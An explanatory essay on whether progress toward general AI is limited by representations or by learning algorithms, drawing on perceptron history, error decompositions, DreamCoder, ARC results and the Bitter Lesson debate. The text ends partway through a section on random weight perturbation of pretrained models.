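# Is General Intelligence Limited by Internal Representations or by Learning Algorithms?

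## The two parts of a learner and what it means for one to be the bottleneck

In machine learning, a computer system gets its abilities from data instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. Any such system has two parts, a representation and a learning algorithm. The representation is the form in which the system can hold what it knows, such as a list of weighted features, a set of if-then rules, a program, or the pattern of activity inside a neural network. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data or reward into particular contents for that form.

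Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about whether representations or learning algorithms now limit progress towards it, and the answer affects what work is needed. If present systems lack a form of representation that could hold the knowledge an AGI would need, more data and longer training will eventually stop helping, and someone will have to invent a better form. If the form is already rich enough, the missing knowledge is in principle learnable, and the task is to learn it with feasible amounts of data and computation.

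### A space and a way to search it

A spam filter takes as input a long row of ones and zeros, one for each word in a dictionary, marking whether the word occurs in an email. It outputs "spam" or "not spam". A learner receives several thousand emails that people have labelled and returns one such filter. The set of all filters it could have returned is its hypothesis space.

In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Pedro Domingos divides every learner into three components. Representation is the formal language in which the learner writes its answer. The choice of language fixes the hypothesis space, which is the set of answers the learner can possibly reach. Evaluation is the function that scores those answers, and optimisation is the method of searching for one with a high score. Domingos calls all three together a learning algorithm. The dispute about bottlenecks needs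 a narrower sense, in which the learning algorithm is only evaluation and optimisation, and representation is separate.

The expressive power of a representation is the set of functions it can represent with some setting of its contents. Learnability also depends on the learning algorithm. A function is learnable if the algorithm can find a setting that represents it, using a feasible amount of data and computation. Domingos warns that a function can be representable without being learnable. Almost every flexible representation has a theorem showing that it can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, and its proponents find this reassuring. But a standard decision-tree learner (a tree of yes/no questions with an answer at each leaf) cannot learn a tree with more leaves than it has training examples, even though the representation includes such trees. A search can also stop at a candidate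 that is better than all its neighbours but still far from the best.

Making the space as large as possible does not solve the problem either. Domingos gives the example of learning a yes/no function of 100 yes/no variables from a million examples. That leaves 2^100 minus a million cases with no label, and without some assumption about the function, no learner can do better on them than flipping a coin. Learning is possible because real-world functions are not drawn at random from all possible ones, so a learner that favours, say, smooth or simple functions can generalise, meaning it can do well on cases it has not seen.

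### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turn the distinction into arithmetic. Let E(f) be the average error of a function f on new cases from the same source as the training data. Four functions matter. The best possible one is f\*. The best one inside the learner's family F is f_F. The member of F with the lowest error on the n training examples is f_n. The one that the search actually returns is g_n, which differs from f_n because searches usually stop early. Then

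E(g_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(g_n) − E(f_n)]

where each term is an average over the possible training sets. The middle quantities cancel, so the equation holds exactly. The first bracket is the approximation error, the price of a family that does not contain the best function. The second is the estimation error, the price of judging candidates by a finite sample. The third is the optimisation error, the price of an imperfect search.

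Bottou and Bousquet also set out what typically happens when one quantity changes and the others stay put:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of functions | falls | rises | left open | rises |
| More training examples | unchanged | falls | left open | rises |
| Less exact search | unchanged | unchanged | rises | falls |

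A large approximation error suggests that the representation is the bottleneck, and a large optimisation error suggests that the learning algorithm is. Estimation error is harder to assign because it depends on both the number of examples and the size of the family, so a richer representation can increase it while reducing approximation error. The top row has an open entry because general theory does not establish whether a richer representation makes the search easier or harder.

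Very large neural networks make it even harder to tell which part is the bottleneck. Bottou and Bousquet assume that exactly one member of the family fits the training data best. In a network with more adjustable numbers than examples, many settings may fit the data perfectly but give different answers on new cases, so the search determines which one the learner ends up with. The classical trade-off between approximation and family size suggests that such networks should not be able to learn at all, but in practice they do, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that the theory does not prove that they can't. Domingos, following Judea Pearl, had already noted that the size of the space is a rough guide at best, and that the procedure for choosing from it is what counts.

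Existing theory is not yet enough to compute the three terms for a leading AI system and see which is largest. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what mathematicians can guarantee about neural networks. The classical guarantees assume that the optimisation error is zero, and the review's main proofs that control all three terms at once apply to networks with a special parallel structure and a constrained training method. For the systems people use, the evidence has to come from experiments.

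### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by some parameters (weights), adds others (biases), and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A network with two inputs, one intermediate ("hidden") layer of three units and one output has 13 parameters, nine for the hidden layer and four for the output.

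A network's architecture is its layout of layers and connections, which determines its expressive power. Its activations are the numbers that flow through the hidden layers when an input arrives, and researchers call these representations too. The word therefore covers both what a network could hold and what training leads it to hold. On what a network could hold, Jiao and colleagues recall the classical result that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any precision, given enough units. The result doesn't specify how many units are enough, and it doesn't cover training.

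Training usually means gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. For each parameter the computer works out the slope, meaning how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

where η sets the size of the step. The stochastic version estimates the slope from one example or a small batch. It is a sloppy optimiser, but each step is cheap, so it gets through far more examples in the same time. Bottou and Bousquet compared four gradient methods under a fixed time limit and found that the stochastic ones gave the best performance on new cases even though they were the worst at minimising the training loss. Their analysis covers families that are linear in the parameters, with bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks do not have. Still, it is a caution against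 equating a better learning algorithm with a more exact search.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current ones are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token's vector. This moves information from any earlier point in the text to the current one in a single step. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the two operations repeat for a fixed number of layers. The number of consecutive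 steps behind each output token is therefore the same however long the text is, which restricts what the model can compute without writing intermediate steps.

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size vector, called its state, which it updates at each token using the previous state and the new input. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text, but everything the network retains has to fit into the state. Classic versions are also slow to train because the computation for each token can't start until the previous one is finished. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones.

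Language model training has two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is that probability. Post-training adjusts those parameters further for particular tasks or behaviour, either by training on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Because post-training normally leaves the architecture unchanged, a gain from it is, on its face, a gain from the learning side.

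### How the question arose

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) proposed the perceptron to illustrate what intelligent systems have in common, apart from the special conditions of any particular organism. A perceptron starts from a fixed set of feature detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 for a given picture. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Earlier models of the neuron also compared a weighted sum with a threshold, but Rosenblatt added a way to adjust the weights from examples (*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, 2026).

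The perceptron's learning rule changes the weights w only when the perceptron gets an example wrong, replacing w with w + yx. Here x is the vector of feature outputs, with one constant entry for the threshold, and y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the rule reaches such a setting after finitely many corrections.

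*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits this simple version of the proof to Novikoff. Suppose a unit vector separates the examples with margin γ, no example vector is longer than R, and the weights w start at zero. Each correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of the unit vector, so after k corrections w has length at least kγ. The rule corrects w only after a mistake, when yx points away from w or at right angles to it, so each correction adds at most R² to w's squared length. Hence k²γ² ≤ kR², so k is at most (R/γ)².

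Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT observed in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) that the perceptron was known to learn anything within its scope. The learning half of this machine therefore looked finished, and they thought the interesting question was what its scope is. They could find nothing on that in the large perceptron literature. They measured the difficulty of a property by its order, the smallest k such that a weighted vote of detectors, each looking at no more than k points of the picture, can decide whether the property holds. Convexity has order at most 3, because it is enough to check, for every pair of points in the figure, that the midpoint is in it too. Connectedness, meaning that the figure is all in one piece, has no finite order.

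In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert show that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each of its detectors covers only a small patch of the picture. One version of the argument starts with a long figure in two pieces and two small alterations to it, one at each end. Either alteration alone makes the figure connected, but both together leave it in two pieces (the pattern of the logical exclusive-or, "one or the other but not both"). The original figure must score below the threshold, and the left alteration must lift the sum above it while affecting only detectors near the left end. The right alteration must do the same through a separate group of detectors. With both alterations, the two increases add up, so the perceptron classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. As Minsky and Papert remark, the proof has nothing to do with learning, so no training method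 could get round it.

Later writers often attribute a maxim to Minsky and Papert's book. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) states it as the claim that no machine can learn to recognise an object unless it has, at least potentially, some scheme for representing it. That sentence is not in the book's introduction, and on its own it is close to a truism, since a learner cannot return a solution it cannot represent. The introduction makes a more interesting claim, about speed: "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". Minsky and Papert support it with two complaints that concern learning as much as representation. The first is that a perceptron can represent some properties only if its largest weight is absurdly bigger than its smallest, which makes the solution useless in practice. The second is that a guarantee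 of eventual success is empty for a machine with finitely many states, since trying every setting in turn would also succeed eventually. They report that in some geometric cases the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

Minsky had already described a problem with search in his 1960 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He discussed hill-climbing, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. People usually worried that it would get stuck on a minor peak. For really hard problems, Minsky expected something worse, flat regions where small steps change nothing and so don't show which direction to take.

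The dominant account blames *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural network research. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Minsky and Papert replied in the book's 1988 edition that the work had already slowed for lack of new results. The limits they proved apply to perceptrons with one adjustable layer, so *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) reads the book's best-known result as a representational bottleneck of that architecture, not as a result about networks with more layers. A hidden layer that recodes the input removes the obstacle in principle, but researchers lacked a good way to train one, and such a method came into wide use only in the 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discusses a network with a trained hidden layer that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, and wonders whether to be more impressed that it learned or that it took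 so long.

In 1969, the bottleneck for the single-layer machine was clearly the representation. For the field as a whole, it looks more like the learning algorithm, because it was easy to draw a network with more layers but there was no satisfactory way to train one.

### Holding one part fixed

The bottleneck is the part of a learner whose improvement would raise capability most while the other part stays the same. Defined this way, it can be identified by experiment. With the data and computing budget fixed, researchers first measure how well a learner does on new cases. They measure again after changing the representation but keeping the objective and optimiser, and a third time after restoring the original representation and changing the learning algorithm. The part whose change improves performance more is the bottleneck for that task and budget.

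The qualification about budget matters because the amount of data can change which representation does better. Domingos describes a comparison, averaged over 100 runs, in which the true answer was always a set of if-then rules over 64 yes/no features. One learner searched for rules. The other, naive Bayes, weighs each feature separately and cannot represent most such rule sets. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes was more accurate, although it levelled off at around 70%. Its limited representation starts to matter only when there is enough data for the rule learner to benefit from its richer one.

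Other difficulties are harder to design away. Comparing the gains from a new architecture and a new optimiser is fair only if the two changes are equally large, and it is unclear what would make them so. One way to put the gains on the same scale is to measure how much less computation the changed system needs to reach the old performance. A new architecture also changes the loss landscape that gradient descent searches. The search therefore differs even when the optimiser's code is the same, and a gain that looks like richer representation may really come from easier learning.

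A separate check is whether some setting of the existing parameters would solve the task. A researcher can try to construct one by hand or prove that none exists. If one exists but training doesn't find it, expressive power was not the obstacle. If a proof rules it out, as with the perceptron and connectedness, no learning algorithm can solve the task until the representation changes.

If representation is the limit, current architectures should be unable to express solutions to important tasks, and a richer form of representation should bring large gains with the same training method. If the learning algorithm is the limit, current architectures should be able to represent many solutions that training fails to find, and new objectives or optimisers should bring large gains without a change of architecture.

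The limit may also lie in the combination of representation and learning algorithm. The history of the perceptron shows how that could happen. No better learning rule could have enabled a single layer to compute connectedness, extra layers were of little use until someone could train them, and the large gains came when both changed. In such a case, changing one part while holding the other fixed gives disappointing results either way, and the experimenter will miss the larger gain unless they also try both changes together. The combination can also matter when two representations can both express the function. Domingos notes that machines that add up simple functions centred on individual examples need 2^n of them to compute whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, while a representation with more layers does it at a size proportional to n and may need exponentially less data to learn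 it. The practical advantage of the deeper representation is that it could make the function easier to learn, provided that someone has an algorithm able to train it.

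## What simple learners gain from conditional and richer representations

A weighted sum of features is one of the simplest things a machine can learn. If only the features change and the learner stays the same, any improvement comes from the representation. In small enough cases, the experiment can be done with pencil and paper.

### Exclusive-or and one extra feature

Exclusive-or, the pattern behind the perceptron's failure on connectedness, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear rule outputs f(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, so f(0,0) + f(1,1) always equals f(1,0) + f(0,1), because both sums come to w1 + w2 + 2b. But the correct answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Every linear rule is therefore off by at least 0.5 in at least one of the four cases. The rule with the smallest total squared error outputs 0.5 every time, so it does no better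 than a learner that ignores its inputs.

Now give the same learner a third feature, the product x1·x2. It still computes a weighted sum, and the same fitting method now finds x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is exactly right:

| x1 | x2 | Correct answer | Best linear rule | With the product feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

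The product makes the representation conditional, meaning that one input's effect on the output can depend on another input. Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x2 is 1.

The extra feature seems easy to find because there was only one product to try. With n inputs, the same problem becomes Domingos's question of whether the number of ones is odd. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the product of all n inputs is a single feature that answers it. But there are 2^n possible products of subsets of the inputs, so a learner with 100 inputs and no hint about which product matters would have to include about 10^30 of them.

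Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with animals. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns which cues predict food. After each trial, every cue that was present changes its associative strength V by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

where α and β set the speed of learning, λ is 1 if food came and 0 if it didn't, and V_total is the summed strength of all the cues present. With equal learning speeds this is gradient descent on a weighted sum. In a "negative patterning" experiment, a light alone brings food and a tone alone brings food, but the two together bring nothing. Animals can learn to respond to each cue and hold back when both appear. The rule cannot produce this. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the light and the tone each settle at around 1/3, so the pair comes to 2/3, and the rule predicts the strongest response on the only trials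 without food.

The usual repair adds a configural cue, an internal cue that is present only when the light and the tone occur together. Strengths of 1, 1 and −2, the same as in exclusive-or, then fit all three kinds of trial, and the learning rule doesn't change. But the theorist adds the cue after seeing which problem the animal solved, and an animal surrounded by many stimuli faces the same explosion of possible combinations as the learner with 100 inputs.

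### Context in a sequence

An input's meaning can also depend on what came before it. For example, a learner might watch the repeating sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, … and predict each symbol by counting how often it has followed the current context. Its loss, like a language model's, is the negative log of the probability p it gave to the symbol that occurred. Measured in bits, this is −log₂ p, so a certain and correct prediction has a loss of zero and an even guess has a loss of one bit.

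| Previous symbols in the context | What the counts converge to | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 comes up two times in three | 0.918 bits |
| One | After 0, always 1; after 1, an even chance | 0.667 bits |
| Two | After 0,1 comes 1; after 1,1 comes 0; after 1,0 comes 1 | 0 bits |

The middle figure is 2/3 of a bit because the previous symbol is a 0 one time in three, when the learner is certain of the next symbol, and a 1 two times in three, when it loses a full bit. The figures are long-run averages, since a counter needs a few repetitions before its counts are reliable. Every row uses the same counting method. Without context, more data would not bring the average loss below 0.918 bits.

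### Sharing experience between contexts

A learner usually doesn't know in advance how far back it needs to look, and each extra binary symbol of history doubles the number of possible contexts. With 96 symbols there are about 8 × 10^28. Nearly every context the learner meets is then new, so a separate counter for each has no earlier observations to predict from. To generalise, the learner must share experience between similar contexts.

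Context tree weighting, a prediction method from the 1990s, does this by grouping contexts according to how they end. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, adapted it for an agent that acts as well as predicts. Its building block is the prediction suffix tree. To predict the next bit, one starts with the last bit and works backwards, following the tree's branches until reaching a leaf. The leaf holds a probability that the next bit is 1, estimated as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) after a zeros and b ones have been seen in that context. A tree can use many past bits in some contexts and few in others. The right tree for the repeating sequence 0, 1, 1 has three leaves. It predicts 1 if the last bit was 0, and uses the bit before that only if the last bit was 1.

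The method averages the predictions of every tree up to a maximum depth D instead of choosing one. Each tree starts with weight 2^−Γ, where Γ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth, so bigger trees start with less weight. The three-leaf tree has five nodes, so its starting weight is 1/32 for any D above 2. The learner can therefore use a huge family of representations and still lose at most five bits more in total than that tree would alone, however long the sequence runs and however many other trees are included.

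There are far too many trees to average one at a time, since their number grows roughly as 2^(2^D). The algorithm keeps counts at every node instead, and computes

P_w(node) = ½ · P_counts(node) + ½ · P_w(child 0) · P_w(child 1)

where P_counts is the probability that the node's own counter gave to all the bits it has seen. (At the maximum depth, P_w is just P_counts.) The first term covers trees that stop at this node and the second covers trees that go on. The value at the root is exactly the weighted average over all the trees, and a new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to D.

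Veness and colleagues used this to approximate AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. The approximation replaces the programs with suffix trees and AIXI's exhaustive look-ahead with a search that samples possible futures. It came close to the best possible score on eight small tasks without knowing their rules in advance. On a three-card poker game it averaged 0.06 per round, which matches the optimum of 1/18 to two decimal places, but it needed five million steps of experience. In a version of Pacman where it could sense only nearby walls, food and visible ghosts, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

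In one comparison, Veness and colleagues kept the model class but replaced the planner's search with a cruder method that compares only the immediate actions and then plays on at random. Six of the eight scores hardly changed. The score for rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and the score for a task that requires several actions in the right order fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The researchers suspect that an accurate model matters more than deep planning on tasks this modest.

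Their theory also gives an unusually clear way to tell when the representation is at fault. They prove that if the family contains a model close enough to the truth, the total squared error of the predictions stays bounded. So if the predictions never become good, the family contains no good model. They expect this to happen with real images or sound. Even where a suffix tree could model the data, it might have to be so large that learning it would take an impractical amount of experience. They propose replacing "the last D bits" with D yes/no questions about the whole history. The efficient averaging still works with any such questions, but someone has to come up with them.

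### Designed features on Atari games

The Atari 2600 games gave researchers a harder test of the same idea, because the raw input is a picture. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play from the screen, and reached 75% of a human player's score in 29 of 49 games. Its neural network learned features and the values of actions together. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's performance a linear learner could match if it had suitable features.

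Their learner estimates the future reward of each action as a weighted sum of yes/no features, and adjusts the weights when the reward and the next estimate together differ from its prediction. They kept this rule and enriched the features in stages. The first set divides the screen into 224 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each. The second records relative positions, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. The third compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier to capture movement. The last replaces coloured pixels with "blobs", connected patches of one colour that roughly correspond to objects. The number of possible features rises from 28,672 to about 115 million, most of which never occur.

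| Game | Best earlier linear features | Relative positions | With movement | With blobs | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Breakout | 5 | 7 | 15 | 47 | 401 |
| Space Invaders | 250 | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |
| Q\*bert | 614 | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| Asterix | 987 | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |
| Frostbite | 217 | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 |
| Star Gunner | 1,070 | 1,355 | 1,020 | 1,228 | 57,997 |

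The first column of scores comes from a shorter training run, so part of the improvement in the second comes from extra training. With equal training, relative positions still beat all the earlier general-purpose feature sets in 41 of 53 games, and raised the Pong score from −19 to 5. Adding movement helped in 40 of 49 games. Blobs were less reliable. The score halved in Asterix, probably because blobs merge separate objects there.

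The linear learner's median run out of 24 beat DQN's score in 21 of 49 games, and its best run did so in 32. Liang and colleagues call the linear learner competitive, "albeit likely slightly worse overall". The comparison is rough because DeepMind reported only one run per game and used the score from that run's best point, so nobody knows how typical its scores were. DQN did best in shooting games and in games like Breakout that need a view of the whole screen, which features built from pairs of objects cannot provide.

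We can learn a lot about representation from this result, because the only things learned were the weights of a plain sum. But the designers got their ideas by studying DQN, and their features imitate how its network applies the same small detectors all over the screen and takes in several frames at once. They showed that in many games the general form of DQN's representation mattered more than the particular features it learned for each game, but not that people would have found this form without the network to study.

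### Programs as representations

Tiles, suffixes and pairs of blobs each suit one kind of data, but a programming language can in principle express any computable regularity. In *Program Representation for General Intelligence* (2009), Looks and Goertzel argue for representing knowledge as programs because programs are precise and compact, can use and rearrange the results of other programs, and break down into subprograms. Compactness matters to them as much as expressive power, so they exclude some restricted logical forms that can express every yes/no function of yes/no inputs but can express only a few of those functions briefly.

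Looks and Goertzel give four reasons why programs are hard to learn. Programs have no fixed size, so they don't fit methods that adjust a fixed list of numbers. Many different programs do the same thing, so a search wastes time on duplicates. A tiny change to the text can completely change the behaviour, so a step-by-step search has no gradual improvement to follow. And some programs take vastly longer to run than others. Looks and Goertzel propose keeping programs in standard forms that remove some of this disorder, for example by shortening "x and x and y" to "x and y". They had already shown that, for yes/no functions, such a form makes similarity of text a better guide to similarity of behaviour. For richer programs they offer this as a hypothesis.

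They also point out that with unlimited computation, the choice of programming language would hardly matter. Any general language can express what any other can, and a language's built-in preferences soon have little effect. So when one general language works better than another, it is because a search finds the right program faster.

The clearest demonstration is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a system that writes programs and extends its own language in a cycle of three phases. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each given by a few examples. In one sleep phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions share, including fragments that appear only after it rewrites the programs in equivalent ways, and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. In the other sleep phase, it generates practice problems from the library and trains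 a neural network to predict which functions a new problem is likely to need.

Given 109 training tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the n-th largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program uses five function calls and took less than ten minutes of search to find. Written out in the original functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. The work grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. For example, choosing from 20 functions at each of 32 calls gives about 4 × 10^41 candidates. Doubling the choice to 40 but cutting the length to five calls leaves about 100 million. The neural network also reduces the number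 of functions worth trying at each step.

Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Under the competition's looser limits it solved 84.3%, while the best entrant, which used a human-written library for each problem, solved 82.4%. In another test, DreamCoder started with little more than arithmetic and list operations and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and identities. In the process it built the basics of vector algebra, and then an inverse-square pattern that applies to both gravity and electric force.

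Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with one component removed at a time. It solved fewer new tasks in every domain without library building or without the neural network. The gap was widest in drawing pictures and building block towers, where the full system solved nearly 100% of tasks and no reduced version or rival system solved more than 60%. Runs with deeper libraries solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). The network improved performance at any given library depth and also led to deeper libraries. In this debate, the library counts as a representation and the network as part of the search, and each made the other more useful.

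DreamCoder's learned representation made solutions learnable without adding expressive power. In its most minimal test, the system started with a handful of functions from 1959 Lisp and a device that allows any recursive function to be written, so it could already express everything it later learned. It still took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises, and it reinvented the standard tools of functional programming in the process. The researchers also helped by choosing the starting functions, the type of neural network and, for most domains, 100 to 200 related tasks.

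### Writing a program or predicting the answer

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) discusses a program that T. G. Evans wrote in 1964 to solve shape puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?" The program describes figures A and C in terms such as "a square below a circle", works out how the description of A must change to fit B, applies that change to the description of C, and picks the answer that matches best. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests, but it never improved with experience. A well-chosen representation let it reach that level without learning, though only on this type of question.

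The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a modern set of similar puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One approach, called induction, is to write a program that reproduces the examples and run it on the new grid. The other, called transduction, is to predict the answer grid directly.

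Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared writing programs with predicting outputs directly. They trained one copy of a small language model, with eight billion parameters, to write Python programs and another to output grids, using the same practice problems. On 400 test tasks, the program writer solved 11.1% and the direct predictor 13.5%, but the sets of tasks they solved overlapped surprisingly little. To rule out chance, they retrained the models from different random starting points, and each type solved much the same tasks as before. The program writer did better on counting and on combining several ideas, while the direct predictor did better on more perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

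Li and colleagues note that with unlimited training data the two models should converge, since either could represent the other's answers. With finite data, the form of the answer determined which tasks the model learned. The form also changes what can be done at test time. A program can be checked against the examples and discarded if it fails, so the program writer can make thousands of attempts, while the direct predictor has no such check. With larger training sets and 20,000 attempts per task, programs reached 38%. Direct prediction reached 43%, with some further training on each test task's own examples. Using programs first and direct prediction as a fallback gave 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% and far below the best person's 97.8%. In a version with only a few hundred attempts, programs reached 14% and direct prediction 32%. So even in this controlled comparison, which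 representation is better depends on how much search is possible.

The practice problems came from 100 to 160 programs that Li and colleagues wrote by hand, which another language model then varied and recombined into as many as 400,000. They say that a more compelling system would discover the knowledge in these programs for itself. Beyond a certain number of hand-written programs, adding more helped little, while generating more variations kept improving results.

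The same split appeared in the public competition. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40%, and that every top score combined both. Chollet took this as support for a general view he set out with Mike Knoop, his co-founder of the prize, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). They distinguish intelligence from skill at known tasks. Skill is like a road network, which connects fixed places, while intelligence is more like a road-building company. Chollet argues that language models mostly retrieve memorised programs, and fail when a simple problem takes an unfamiliar form. He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One compares things by a continuous measure of similarity, as in perception and intuition, and transformers are good at it. The other compares the exact structure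 of discrete programs, as in reasoning, and he thought transformers were poorly suited to it. He proposed searching through programs, with a neural network to suggest where to look, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick the few moves worth calculating.

At the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in a chain of thought, scored 21%. Knoop and Chollet concluded that something as fundamental as deep learning might be missing. Two months later, the organisers reported that its successor, o3, had scored 75.7% within their cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. Newer language models have passed 90% on the original benchmark, and the organisers have moved on to harder versions.

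These scores count against the stronger form of Chollet's claim, that deep learning would need a separate program-search engine to solve such tasks, because the models that solved them are language models with additional reinforcement learning. Chollet replies that o3 in effect searches through programs written out as chains of thought. If so, he was right about the kind of representation the tasks require but wrong that it had to be built in, since the model learned to produce it during training.

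### The bitter lesson and the replies to it

The same pattern is familiar from other parts of the field. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that when researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method based on search and learning overtakes the system by using more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers design their systems as if the amount available were fixed.

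On this view the Atari features above are a typical short-term win. DeepMind's MuZero later learned 57 Atari games, along with chess, Go and shogi, with no hand-made features. In his notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen accepts that MuZero supports the argument, but he disputes Sutton's account of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, but it also judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture another. This feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a self-taught system like MuZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997.

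He mainly objects to the word "ultimately". It could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson doesn't help predict what will work best over the next decade. He also reports that physicists who use machine learning find some problems close to hopeless for standard networks but solvable once the designer builds in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested to him that the lesson holds mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

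The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks objected that the famous successes of general methods all took much human ingenuity. *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, a 2021 chapter by AI100's Stanford-hosted panel, partly agrees with him. The panel noted that even systems that learn nearly everything benefit from an architecture suited to the task, such as convolutional networks for images and transformers for language. It also thought that general methods were reaching their limits and that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. Five years later, deep learning is still dominant, which gives some support to Sutton's view.

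Representations still matter under Sutton's argument. MuZero could not play without the features inside its network, and the features that lost out in chess and Atari were the ones people had written by hand. The lesson is about where a good representation comes from, and most of the cases above leave that question open. Somebody who already knew the answer added the product to exclusive-or and the configural cue to the theory of conditioning. Context tree weighting finds the relevant context by itself, but only among the endings of the history. DreamCoder comes closest to supplying its own representation, and it needs a learning procedure to do so.

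A gain from a richer representation is therefore weaker evidence that representation is the bottleneck. Representation is the bottleneck if a person can supply the missing features, but if the system must find them itself, the lack of good features is also a failure of the learning algorithm that should have produced them. So far, the most productive source of features has been training large neural networks on broad data before choosing a task for the features.

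## How little learning is needed once a model is pretrained

Post-training usually takes hundreds of small steps, each guided by a score or an example. If a pretrained network already contains most of what a task needs, a much cruder search should do nearly as well. Gan and Isola (2026) tried one of the crudest in *Neural Thickets*, changing all the weights at random and keeping whatever scored best.

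### Guessing the weights

Let θ be the list of a model's pretrained weights and s(θ) its score on some task. Add to every weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and spread σ, and call the list of these numbers ε. Gan and Isola define the solution density at margin m as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

which is the share of random changes that raise the score by at least m. They used σ = 0.005.

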